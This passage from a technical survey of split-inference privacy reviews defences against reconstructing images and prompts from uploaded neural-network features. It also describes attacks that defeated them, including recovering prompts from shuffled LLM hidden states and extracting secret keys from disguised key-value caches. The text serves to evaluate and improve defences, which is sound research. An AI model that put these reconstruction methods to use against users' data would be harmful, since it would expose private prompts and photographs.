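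A designer can shrink the network so that more layers fit on the device, which makes a late cut practical. *PATROL* (2024) does this by pruning weights, but it also trains the network against a simulated attacker, which changes the weights.

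## Training the encoder to hide the input

*PATROL* belongs to a family of defences that change the encoder's weights, so that its features serve the task but make reconstruction difficult. Most of these defences follow one recipe:

minimise L_task + λ L_leak

L_task is the server's error on its task, and L_leak is a score that rises as the features reveal more of the input. A larger λ gives more weight to privacy relative to accuracy. The office sensor's speaker-adversarial training used this method to hide one trait. Defences for photographs usually try to hide the whole picture, and they differ mainly in how they measure leakage.

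### Penalising resemblance

Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, measured leakage with distance correlation, which compares two tables of distances. One table records how far apart each pair of photographs in a batch is in pixels, and the other how far apart the same pair is in features. If similar photographs have similar features, the tables match and the distance correlation is close to 1. If the tables are unrelated, it is close to 0. The training loss is

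α₁ DCOR(X, Z) + α₂ CCE(Y_true, Y)

Here X is the batch of photographs, Z is their features, CCE is the usual classification error, and the two α's set the balance.

In one test, NoPeek lowered the distance correlation between inputs and features from 0.6 to 0.22, while accuracy fell much less. On faces, a network trained this way still predicted age, race and sex with 82 per cent accuracy, and a decoder's reconstructions came to resemble the average face. Random noise strong enough to prevent reconstruction reduced the same network's accuracy to chance. But Vepakomma and colleagues judged the reconstructions mostly by eye, used one basic decoder design, and acknowledged that a better one might exist.

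An input can also be fully recoverable from features that have a low distance correlation with it. Suppose a pixel has 1,000 evenly spaced brightness levels, and the encoder has 1,000 outputs and switches on a different one for each level. The features for any two levels are then equally far apart, however close the levels are. The distance correlation over all the levels is about 0.22, the same as NoPeek's, but anyone who knows which output corresponds to each level can read off the exact brightness.

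*Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) demonstrated this weakness with a real network and celebrity faces. It trained an encoder to minimise distance correlation and still let a decoder reconstruct the input, and the encoder achieved both. An honest designer wouldn't train an encoder this way, but the result shows that inputs can be reconstructed even when distance correlation is low.

### Removing the revealing channels

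Convolutional features come in channels, each a grid showing where one pattern appears. The DISCO defence (Singh, Chopra and colleagues, 2020) sets some of the channels to zero before upload. A small filter network chooses which ones to remove for each photograph.

During training, a simulated attacker tries to reconstruct the photograph from the channels that remain. The filter's weights change to minimise

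ρ L_util − L_priv

L_util is the server's error, L_priv is the simulated attacker's error, and ρ sets the balance between them. The attacker keeps training to reduce L_priv. The encoder trains only for the task, so a designer could swap in a different filter to hide something else.

Removing channels from an ordinary encoder would achieve little, because many channels show much the same picture. DISCO therefore cuts the photograph into 64 tiles and makes a separate channel from each, so removing a channel removes information about one area of the photograph.

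On faces, DISCO reduced the SSIM of reconstructions from a search using the encoder's weights from 0.88 to 0.38, and reduced accuracy from 97.4 to 95.7 per cent. A trained decoder did better than the search and produced realistic faces, but Singh and colleagues judged that these no longer showed the same person. The choice of removed channels depends on the photograph, so it may leak information, as the positions of the largest features did.

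Singh and colleagues warn that judging a defence by the attacker used in training "may give a false sense of privacy". They tested three defences meant to hide a person's sex in celebrity photographs. Newly trained attackers guessed it correctly between 61 and 78 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent without a defence, so one defence made the attackers more accurate. DISCO did best, but it was less effective when the secret was closely tied to the task. When the task was to detect smiles, DISCO only lowered an attacker's accuracy at telling whether the mouth was open from 81.4 to 78.3 per cent.

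### Training against a simulated attacker

Li, Rakin and colleagues, in *ResSFL*, designed their defence for devices that jointly train a network with a server, but the resulting encoder can also be used for split inference. Its leakage score is the quality of a simulated attacker's reconstructions:

minimise over the encoder and server, maximise over D: L_CE + λ SSIM(D(z), x)

L_CE is the classification error and D is the simulated attacker's decoder. Each training step first improves D, then adjusts the encoder to make D's reconstructions worse without losing classification accuracy. The encoder also passes its features through a narrow layer, typically with eight channels.

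The defence works only if D, the decoder used in training, is strong. When Li and colleagues used a small decoder, its reconstructions stayed poor throughout training, so the penalty did little to make the encoder hide more of the input, and a larger decoder could still invert the features. But running a strong decoder takes more than three times as much computation as running the encoder, which is too much for small devices. ResSFL therefore trains the encoder on a powerful machine first, and the devices then adapt it to their own task using a small decoder.

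Li and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using a network split after two layers. Without a defence, the network was 68.5 per cent accurate and the reconstructions had a mean squared error of 0.005, where a higher error means better protection.

| Defence | Accuracy | Error, simplest decoder | Error, best decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 58.4% | 0.016 | 0.011 |
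| Randomly dropped features | 57.8% | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Narrow layer alone | 63.4% | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| NoPeek's penalty | 62.1% | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| ResSFL | 67.5% | 0.072 | 0.050 |

NoPeek's penalty seemed to protect the photographs well against the simplest decoder, but the best decoder reduced the reconstruction error by almost two thirds. ResSFL resisted the best decoder much better on these photographs. On faces, it reduced accuracy more, from 82.2 to 65.2 per cent, and the reconstruction error was still only 0.021.

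ResSFL was far worse at hiding inputs when Xia, Yu and colleagues tested it in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025). They trained their own version on CIFAR-100, with nearly the same accuracy. Li and colleagues had measured a PSNR of 14.2 decibels and an SSIM of 0.547 for the reconstructed images. Xia and colleagues' decoder reached 22.9 decibels and 0.866, and their second attack reached 27.0 decibels. Their attackers could train on the classifier's full training set, more data than Li and colleagues had allowed. The encoders may also have differed, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole gap.

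### Cleaning the features first

In 2022, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, introduced an attack designed for defended features. Called sensitive feature distillation, it tries to undo the disguise before reconstructing the picture. The attacker can query the defended encoder and has images similar to the victim's. The attack works as follows:

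1. The attacker trains an ordinary, undefended classifier, called a shadow model, on those images.
2. The attacker runs each image through both encoders, which gives a pair of defended features z and clean features zₛ.
3. A cleaning network M learns to turn z into zₛ by minimising ‖M(z) − zₛ‖².
4. A decoder G learns to turn the cleaned features into the image by minimising ‖G(M(z)) − x‖². M and G train together.

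The table shows the SSIM of reconstructed celebrity faces after the second block of a ResNet-50. Undefended features gave 0.785.

| Defence | Ordinary decoder | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a simulated attacker | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| Random noise | 0.289 | 0.500 |
| Randomly dropped features | 0.416 | 0.591 |

Cleaning the defended features reduced the mean squared error of the reconstruction by 74 per cent, from 0.124 to 0.032, when the encoder had been trained with a simulated attacker. Cleaning can't add information about the photograph, by the data-processing inequality, so the defended features must already have contained what the ordinary decoder missed. The clean features probably help by giving the attacker's networks an easier intermediate target.

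Yang and colleagues did not test NoPeek, DISCO or ResSFL itself. Cleaning also helped little at deep cuts, raising the SSIM by only 0.015 when the ResNet was cut after its final averaging layer. On CIFAR-10, the attack still worked when the shadow model's architecture differed from the victim's. Stronger defence settings reduced what the attack recovered but also made the classifier less accurate.

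### FIA-Flow against NoPeek and DISCO

FIA-Flow, the generator-based attack described earlier, has no cleaning step and uses no details of the defence. Ren and colleagues tested it on the first group of layers in ResNet-50. The table shows how often a classifier assigned the reconstruction to the original photograph's class.

| Attack | No defence | Noise and NoPeek | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Image Prior (older search) | 61.0% | 26.9% | 35.9% |
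| FIA-Flow, alignment only | 64.3% | 38.3% | 37.4% |
| FIA-Flow, full attack | 71.3% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

Noise and NoPeek prevent about one in eight of the reconstructions that would otherwise succeed with FIA-Flow. An auditor using only the older search would conclude that they prevent more than half.

Class recognition is a weak test of privacy because the server is meant to learn the class. The pixel scores suggest that much of the rest of the photograph survived too. FIA-Flow's PSNR fell from 30.0 decibels to 27.7 with noise and NoPeek, and to 26.8 with DISCO. These scores correspond to a typical pixel error of about 3 per cent of the brightness range without a defence, and 4 to 5 per cent with one. Stronger settings might protect more while lowering accuracy further.

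### Raising the attacker's uncertainty

Xia and colleagues tried to replace the simulated attacker with a quantity that limits every attacker. Even an attacker who knows the encoder and the exact distribution of inputs can't achieve a lower squared error than the ideal decoder described earlier, which averages the inputs that fit the features. Xia and colleagues proved that this decoder's mean squared error, ξ, satisfies

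ξ ≥ exp(2H(x | z)/d) / (2πe)

Here d is the number of pixel values, and H(x | z) is the conditional entropy, which measures the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the input. The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. The attacker's error therefore limits how high the uncertainty can be, so high uncertainty guarantees a large error.

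For example, suppose the features narrow one pixel's brightness down to a range of width 0.4, with every value in it equally likely. The conditional entropy is ln 0.4, or −0.92 (entropy can be negative for continuous quantities). The bound gives an error of at least 0.0094, and the best possible attacker's actual error is 0.4²/12, or 0.0133.

The next step is to raise H(x | z) during training. The device computes features ẑ and adds Gaussian noise to get z, so

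H(x | z) = H(x) − I(z; ẑ)

H(x) depends only on the photographs, so training has to reduce I(z; ẑ), the information that gets through the noise. To estimate it, Xia and colleagues sort the features into clusters, three for each class. If cluster i contains a share πᵢ of the photographs and has covariance Σᵢ, and the noise has covariance Σₚ, the information is at most

L_C = Σ πᵢ [−log πᵢ + ½ log(|Σᵢ + Σₚ| / |Σₚ|)]

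The first term covers the information about which cluster a photograph belongs to. The second covers differences within a cluster, such as those between two cats, and it shrinks as those differences become small compared with the noise. For a single feature with variance 0.03 and noise with variance 0.01, the second term is ½ ln 4, or 0.69. If training reduces the feature's variance to 0.01, the term falls to 0.35.

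The method, conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), adds λL_C to the training loss of an existing defence and refits the clusters in each pass through the data. Shrinking all the features hides information here because scaling them back up also amplifies the noise, whereas in the previous section it lowered the R² measure without hiding anything.

Xia and colleagues report that CEM raised the reconstruction error without reducing accuracy. They found average increases of 12.9 to 44.8 per cent for new photographs, which matter more in split inference, and up to 48.2 per cent for photographs that the classifier had trained on. The table gives their results for new photographs of faces, reconstructed with a trained decoder. Typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, as a share of the brightness range.

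| Defence | Accuracy | Accuracy with CEM | Typical error | Typical error with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | not tested | 3.3% | not tested |
| NoPeek | 83.4% | 83.8% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| ResSFL | 79.6% | 79.5% | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| PATROL | 79.2% | 79.9% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Noise and a simulated attacker | 80.1% | 80.3% | 12.4% | 14.5% |

CEM consistently helped, but only modestly. Even a 48.2 per cent rise in mean squared error lowers the PSNR by only 1.7 decibels. Averaged over all the defences, the SSIM for faces fell from 0.794 to 0.752. Xia and colleagues did not test whether anyone could identify the people in the reconstructions.

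### What the entropy bound guarantees

The first inequality holds for any attack, but only with the true value of H(x | z). Nobody can calculate that value for photographs, because it depends on H(x), the uncertainty over all possible photographs. Xia and colleagues replace it with a constant and call the result "relative" conditional entropy. Training can therefore raise the estimate, but it can't guarantee an error of at least, say, 0.02. Even with the true value, the guaranteed error might be close to zero, because real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements and their entropy could be very low.

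The formula for L_C assumes that the features follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions. It also gives an upper limit on the information in features with other distributions, provided the cluster shares and covariances are correct, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given covariance. Training estimates these shares and covariances from a limited number of photographs, and if the estimated spread is too small, the features will seem safer than they are. The limit also holds only if the device keeps adding the noise after training.

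Even an exact bound would cover only the average squared error over all photographs. One user's picture could be much easier to reconstruct than average, and a reconstruction with a large pixel error could still identify someone. For the trained system, the bound is an approximation that can guide training but can't guarantee safety. Some evidence supports using it as a guide. When Xia and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 models with different amounts of noise, the measured error rose roughly exponentially with the estimated entropy, as the formula suggests.

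### Testing with an attacker who adapts

Training an encoder against a simulated attacker rewards it for making that attacker fail, whether it destroys information or keeps it in a form that attacker can't read. Suppose a pixel has four equally likely brightness levels, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the encoder sends 2, 4, 1 and 3 respectively. A simulated attacker that can only fit a straight line finds no trend, so it always guesses the average, 2.5, just as it would without the features. Another attacker could still recover every level exactly with a four-row lookup table.

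The simulated attackers used in practice are more flexible than a straight line, but they still have a fixed design and limited training. A later attacker can use a larger decoder, more data, a cleaning network or a pretrained image generator. Xia and colleagues didn't test a cleaning network or a pretrained generator, so the errors they measured may also be higher than a stronger attacker's would be.

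Research on recovering training data has the same problem. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed only a standard attack's loss function and learning rate. On faces, the success rate rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, with the largest increases among the defences with the strongest reported privacy. Against one of these, it rose from 10.5 to 69.2 per cent. Measured success also depended on the classifier used to check the reconstructions. For one network, a standard classifier recognised the right person in 43.0 per cent of the reconstructions, while one trained to resist small deliberate disturbances did so in 90.1 per cent of the same images.

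Smith and colleagues conclude that a defence should withstand an attacker who adapts to it, and that more than one classifier should judge the reconstructions. For uploaded features, this means training new attackers on the defended features after the encoder is final, and tuning each one until it stops improving. As advised earlier, tests should include more than one kind of attack, because a search did better than a decoder against some defences and worse against DISCO. Defences should be compared at equal accuracy, because any of them can hide more of the input by destroying more of the information the server needs.

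Defenders can reply that a defence doesn't need to stop every attacker to be worth using. Xia and colleagues note that these methods generally add no computation when the device is in use, while computing on encrypted data requires a lot of it. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) says it aims to test how well added noise works in practice, not to provide provable guarantees against all possible adversaries. Having to query the encoder, collect suitable images and train a new model will deter some attackers, and blurrier reconstructions reveal less even when the attack succeeds.

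This argument is strongest for low-sensitivity features that the server deletes as soon as it has answered. It is weaker against the server's operator, who may already have the encoder and plenty of computing power. The extra work can also be small, since FIA-Flow needed few training pairs, at least on undefended features. An attacker can also store features today and wait for a better attack, and the user cannot strengthen the defence on data that has already left the device.

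## Scrambling features with a secret key or splitting them among servers

An attacker who can query a trained encoder can practise reconstructing inputs from its features until the reconstructions are good enough. To prevent this, some designs have the user's device transform its features with a secret key, stored on the device, before uploading them. The server computes on the transformed features but cannot reverse the transformation. Other designs split the features among several servers so that no single server receives enough to reconstruct the input.

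### What a rotation preserves

Suppose an encoder produces two features, a and b, and the key K turns them into

K(a, b) = (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b)

This rotates every point by about 53 degrees. The features u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) become (−1, 2) and (1, 3). The inner product u · v is 3 + 2 = 5 before the rotation and −1 + 6 = 5 after it. The squared distance between the two points is also 5 before and after.

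The same holds in any number of dimensions if K is orthogonal, meaning that KᵀK is the identity matrix:

(Ku) · (Kv) = uᵀKᵀKv = u · v

A server can therefore search rotated embeddings as accurately as the originals. It can also run a neural network on rotated features. If the next layer multiplies the features by weights W, the server needs WKᵀ instead, because (WKᵀ)(Kz) = Wz.

This simple version has two flaws. The server obtains Wz, an ordinary set of features one layer deeper, and can attack it in the usual ways, so the scrambling has to continue through every layer. Also, if W is public and has enough independent rows, the server can solve for the key by comparing W with WKᵀ.

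The preserved distances also leak information. Two uploads of the same photograph still match, and similar photographs still lie close together. Jha and colleagues used patterns like these to translate embeddings from an unknown encoder without any known pairs.

### How known inputs reveal the key

An attacker who knows some of the original features can find the key with school algebra. Put d known feature vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Z, and their scrambled versions in a matrix Y. Then Y = KZ, and if the known vectors are independent,

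K = YZ⁻¹

The two pairs above, (1, 2) → (−1, 2) and (3, 1) → (1, 3), are enough to recover all four numbers in K. This works for any linear key, not just a rotation. If the device also adds a little noise, the attacker can collect more pairs and find the key that fits them best.

For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the attacker needs 4,096 independent pairs, or about 3,000 words of known text if every token supplies one. The attacker can then unscramble everything else the device sent under the same key.

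A 2025 proposal for speech features uses several random orthogonal keys instead of one. If each key covers a separate part of the features, the attacker needs a set of known pairs for each key, so the attack takes longer but works the same way. A fresh key for every upload would stop the attack, but the server would then need new weights each time and couldn't compare embeddings stored under different keys.

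### InstaHide and NeuraCrypt

Two well-known schemes scrambled data in more complicated ways. Both were meant for sharing training data, but they relied on the same assumption that a server could learn from scrambled data without being able to read it.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed InstaHide, which blends each private image with several others and then flips the signs of random pixels:

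y = s ∘ (λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ)

The λ's are random mixing weights, and s is a fresh random pattern of +1s and −1s that multiplies the blend pixel by pixel. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 values, so there are 2³⁰⁷² possible sign patterns.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, removed the signs by taking the absolute value of every pixel, so they didn't need to work out which sign pattern InstaHide had used. They then trained a network to recognise when two blends contained the same private image, grouped the blends, and solved for the images that best fit each group. From 5,000 blends in a public challenge from InstaHide's designers, they recovered recognisable versions of the 100 private images. The attack depended on each private image appearing in many blends.

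NeuraCrypt, from Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), passes medical images through a neural network with secret random weights. Its designers published a challenge in which an attacker received a set of X-rays and their encoded versions in scrambled order and had to match them. In *NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021), Carlini, Garg and colleagues matched them all, starting with an advantage of about 1 per cent over guessing and increasing it in steps. An attacker could use the matched pairs to train a decoder, though matching alone doesn't decode an X-ray the attacker has never seen.

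### Language models that compute on shuffled states

Secure multi-party computation is a rigorous cryptographic method that lets several parties compute on data none of them can see. It is slow for language models, mainly because of the non-linear steps. BumbleBee, a protocol that combines this method with encryption, takes about 8 minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, according to *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

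Three faster protocols (PermLLM, STIP and Centaur) reveal shuffled hidden states to one of the parties so that it can compute the non-linear steps directly. STIP and Centaur shuffle the numbers within each token's hidden state. PermLLM also shuffles the order of the tokens at some steps.

The designers argued that nobody could try all the possible orders. *PermLLM* (2024) counts more than 2¹¹⁷ arrangements of one set of intermediate values, but concedes that the protocol is not provably secure in the information-theoretic sense. *CENTAUR* (2024) reports experiments in which existing attacks on the shuffled values produced only garbled text, with scores similar to those for random inputs.

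### Recovering prompts from shuffled states

In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can recover the prompt without searching through the orders. Their basic method tests candidate tokens one position at a time, as SipIt does. The team had earlier detailed the attack in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) and proposed a defence in *Cascade* (2025).

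If the numbers in a hidden state are shuffled, the attacker sorts them, sorts the numbers each candidate token produces, and compares the two lists. In an example from *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, by Pal, Choi and colleagues, a candidate token produces (0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1) and the attacker has observed (0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3). Sorted, both become (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so the token fits.

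If the tokens are out of order too, the attacker compares each candidate with every observed state. Only the first token's state depends on a single token, so only that state matches a one-token prompt. The attacker removes that state, tries each possible second token after the first, and looks for a match among the remaining states. Repeating this recovers both the tokens and their order.

The same prompt gives slightly different hidden states on different hardware, so Thomas and colleagues accepted a match when the distance fell below a threshold tuned on 50 prompts. They also used a language model to rank the likely next tokens, which reduced the average number of candidates tested from half the vocabulary to about 100. Decoding a 50-token prompt from unshuffled states took about two minutes.

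The tests used 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, with both kinds of shuffling applied at once, at six depths in each of two models. The attack perfectly recovered 99.0 to 99.9 per cent of prompts from Gemma 2 and 97.6 to 98.9 per cent from Llama 3.1.

The number of possible orders didn't matter because sorting turns them all into the same list. A thousand numbers can be ordered in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways, but the attacker only needs to identify the token that produced them. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up 65,536 bits, and losing their order removes at most about 43,000. That leaves room for more than 22,000 bits, and identifying a token in Llama 3.1 takes 17.

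STIP and Centaur also cite a theorem that shuffled features have a lower distance correlation with the input than a random projection onto a single number. But Thomas and colleagues point out that a single number can be enough to tell 128,000 tokens apart. A low distance correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the input can't be recovered, which was also a weakness of NoPeek's penalty.

How far the attack breaks each protocol depends on who receives the shuffled states. Thomas and colleagues tested it on shuffled hidden states from ordinary models, not on running copies of the protocols. In STIP and Centaur, the server lacks the table of token embeddings, but many models reuse this table in their output layer, which the server holds in shuffled form. The case against PermLLM is weaker because, in the arrangement the paper describes, the user receives the shuffled values and the model's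 provider does not. Users learn nothing by recovering their own prompts, so the attack matters there only if someone else gets the values.

### Reusing a key in stored caches

Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke a scheme that combines shuffling with secret rotations. It protects the key-value cache, a store of vectors computed from earlier tokens that saves a language model from processing them again. Cloud services often move these caches between machines, where an operator could read them. The scheme, KV-Cloak, disguises a block of b tokens as

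C = SP(VM + A)

V has one row of features per token. M is a secret rotation, A adds a secret marker a to one row, P shuffles the rows, and S, a second secret orthogonal matrix, mixes them. Only P changes from block to block.

The attacker submits a prompt that repeats one token. Every row of V is then the same, so shuffling the rows changes nothing except the marker's position. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible shuffles, but the attacker sees only 16 different results. Subtracting one result from another cancels the repeated token and leaves

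Cᵢ − Cⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ)aᵀ

where sᵢ is column i of S. These differences reveal the marker and lead to the columns of S. The attacker then finds M from the known features of the repeated token. One known vector is enough because KV-Cloak's M only rotates the numbers in pairs. A general orthogonal key would have needed more.

Once they had the keys, Yi and colleagues decoded other people's blocks and looked up each row in a table of the public model's first-layer features. In tests on graphics processors, they recovered every token in 3,000 real chatbot prompts, but not the order of the tokens within each block. A language model then arranged the tokens into text close in meaning to the original. Even without the order, they picked the right password, card number or similar secret from 100 candidates in 97.5 per cent of 100 made-up cases.

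The attack works only if the attacker's prompt and the victim's are processed with the same keys, and Yi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens in practice. Changing the row-level secrets stopped the attacker from using the recovered keys on later requests. For stored caches, Yi and colleagues recommend ordinary encryption, which is possible because a storage system doesn't need to compute on the data it holds.

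### Disguising the whole model

Lin and colleagues' covariant obfuscation disguises the model's weights along with the data. The client secretly permutes the vocabulary, so "fever" might become "carpet". The client then rearranges the model's input and output tables to match, adds noise to them, and multiplies the weights throughout the model by secret matrices that cancel between layers. The server receives only this disguised model. The client replaces every token in its prompts the same way before sending them, and translates the replies back.

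The server runs the disguised model at close to normal speed, and the client does almost no work after the initial preparation. The table shows scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the results of an attack that tries to find the permutation by comparing the disguised weights with the public ones.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, disguised | Tokens recovered | Personal details recovered |
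|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 91.7% | 90.7% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 89.6% | 86.2% | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 87.6% | 84.6% | 25.1% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14 billion | 78.9% | 79.2% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 65.9% | 63.5% | 2.6% | 0% |

The headline claim that attacks recover fewer than 5 per cent of tokens therefore holds for the largest model but not for several smaller ones. Much of the protection comes from the noise. When Lin and colleagues halved the noise in the input table, the attack recovered more than 30 per cent of tokens from a Qwen2.5 model.

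The prompts reach the server as a substitution cipher, in which a word always has the same replacement. Such ciphers are vulnerable to frequency counts, because the most common symbol probably stands for the most common word. Lin and colleagues tested this with medical texts. An attacker with other texts from the same collection had the right token among the top 100 guesses 16.5 per cent of the time, and among the top ten 3.2 per cent.

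Those tests did not include an attacker who already knows some of the client's text. A server that knew one document would learn the replacement for every token in it, and could then read those tokens in every other prompt until the client prepared a new disguised model. Lin and colleagues say they aim for adjustable protection against constrained attackers and offer no guarantee against the worst case.

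### Dividing a prompt among servers

In true secret sharing, a single share reveals nothing about the secret. To share the number 7 using arithmetic that wraps around at 100, a device could pick 52 at random, then send 52 to one server and 55 to another. The two add up to 107, which wraps around to 7. Whatever the secret is, each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, but anyone with both shares can add them to recover the secret. The protection therefore depends on the servers' operators never pooling what they receive, which is called the no-collusion assumption.

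Cascade, the defence that Thomas and colleagues proposed, also relies on this assumption but divides the prompt more simply. Most steps in a language model treat each token separately, so different servers can handle different tokens. Only attention, which mixes information between tokens, needs more than one at a time. Extra servers compute attention for pairs of shares and return partial results, which combine into the exact answer.

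Suppose a server holds the hidden states of tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8. To use the state at position 7, it has to guess tokens 3 to 6 together. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000, so there are about 4 × 10²¹ combinations, far too many to test.

When gaps are short, the protection is weaker than this count implies. Thomas and colleagues cut the search to about 100 candidates per token on average by ranking likely tokens. If the ranking worked as well for four missing tokens in a row, an attacker would need to try about 100 million combinations, which a cloud company could do. Thomas and colleagues suggest that an attacker is unlikely to bridge a gap of three positions, which looks optimistic for ordinary prose. But when eight servers hold clusters of eight tokens, 56 tokens are missing between clusters, and the search is infeasible even with good guesses.

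Thomas and colleagues also trained a language model to fill in the missing text from the first layer's hidden states. The table gives its ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with the original prompt on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Consecutive tokens in a cluster | 4 shares | 8 shares | 12 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Longer clusters make the missing text harder to guess, but each server can read its own tokens directly. Eight tokens in a row are about six words, enough for a patient's name and diagnosis. Servers that compute attention hold parts of two shares, so Cascade divides their work more finely.

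With eight shares, Cascade took 1.6 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-Large, a small language model. Ordinary processing took 0.3 seconds, and two protocols based on secure multi-party computation took 74 and 141 seconds. Cascade sent about 0.2 gigabytes between machines, compared with 27 and 33 for those protocols. But eight shares require eight main servers and at least 64 attention servers, and the test used 18 machines, so some machines must have run several servers. A deployment with a separate operator for each server might be slower.

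If all the main servers pool their shares, they can read the whole prompt without an attack, because each one already has its own tokens in readable form. If only some collude, they can read their combined tokens, and the gaps between those tokens shrink.

### Dividing a photograph among servers

*From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents PrivDFS, a method for images that gives each server a disguised share of the features. The device runs one convolutional layer, mixes and shuffles the channels, adds noise, rearranges patches of the image, and splits the result into three shares. Each server processes its share without contacting the others, and the device combines their outputs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was 92.5 per cent with all three shares and about 10 per cent with only one, no better than guessing.

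Liu and colleagues attacked the shares with a diffusion model trained on a similar collection of images. A server holding one of three shares reconstructed CIFAR-10 photographs with an SSIM of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for ordinary split inference. For celebrity faces, the SSIM fell from 0.84 to 0.13. Three colluding servers out of six did hardly better, with an SSIM of 0.44 on CIFAR-10 and 0.13 on the faces. Getting similar protection on CIFAR-10 by cutting an ordinary network later would have required the device to do 70 times as much computation.

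Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.8 to 92.5 per cent, although the abstract claims "no accuracy loss". On faces it fell by only half a percentage point. Much of the protection comes from rearranging the patches. Without that step, the SSIM on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.91 and accuracy to 96.4 per cent.

A single server may reconstruct inputs much better with more data. In one example from a version of PrivDFS with secret keys, an attacker trained on the full collection reached an SSIM of 0.77 with the right key but only 0.19 with the wrong one. But Liu and colleagues tested at most 16 keys, so an attacker could train a decoder for each and keep the clearest picture. Using 16 keys also lowered accuracy to 85 per cent.

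Liu and colleagues assume that attackers control fewer than half of the servers, and they did not test what happens when all the servers pool their shares. The pooled shares would be the features from a single convolutional layer, altered by mixing, shuffling and some noise. In 2019, Zecheng He and colleagues recovered nearly perfect photographs from unaltered features at that depth, so privacy would depend entirely on those alterations.

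## Adding noise with a provable bound on reconstruction

The evidence for the defences described so far is mostly that the attacks tried against them failed. A guarantee against every attacker would also have to cover attacks not yet invented, even by someone who knows the encoder, has an excellent prior and has unlimited computing power. Random noise makes such guarantees possible because an attacker who knows exactly how the device generates the noise still doesn't know which random numbers it drew. Local differential privacy limits how well anyone can tell which of two inputs produced an upload. Fisher-information bounds limit how accurately anyone can estimate the input.

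### Making any two inputs hard to tell apart

Let M(x) be the noisy features that a device uploads for input x. M satisfies local differential privacy if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible uploads,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller privacy budget ε means stronger protection, and δ allows for rare failures. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so (ignoring δ) any upload is at most 1.65 times as likely to come from one photograph as from another. An attacker who thought two photographs equally likely can become at most 62 per cent sure of either after seeing the upload. Reconstruction software can't improve on this, because the same bound applies to anything it computes from the upload.

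The features of two photographs could be any distance apart, and no fixed amount of noise would hide every possible difference. The device therefore clips the features first. If the feature vector is longer than a limit C, the device shrinks it to length C, so two clipped vectors are never more than Δ = 2C apart. The Gaussian mechanism then adds an independent random number to each feature, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the usual formula:

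σ ≥ (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Suppose a phone clips a 512-number ResNet embedding to length 1 and uses ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. Then Δ is 2, the square root is 4.84, and σ is 4 × 4.84, or about 19.4. Each feature is typically no larger than 0.04. The noise vector has a length of about 19.4 × √512, or 438, compared with at most 1 for the feature vector.

The formula gives more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found that calculating the required noise exactly reduces its variance by at least a third. In this example, the noise could still be as high as 15.8 per feature.

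### Why a single upload can't hide in a crowd

A survey can tolerate this much noise. If a million people upload noisy features and the server only needs the average, the noise in that average shrinks to about 0.02 per feature. But a split-inference server has to answer each person from that person's upload, so it can't average the noise away. *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release* (Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a service that estimates a user's age from a face. The estimate is useful only if different faces produce different uploads, and the guarantee limits how much those uploads can differ.

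Cleverer noise can't avoid this conflict, because the inequality applies to the server as well as the attacker. If an input is equally likely to belong to any of ten classes, the server's accuracy (again ignoring δ) is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 9)

At ε = 0.5 this is 15.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, the paper that broke InstaHide, proved more generally that no encoding of training data can be useful for learning and also satisfy even a weak form of indistinguishability.

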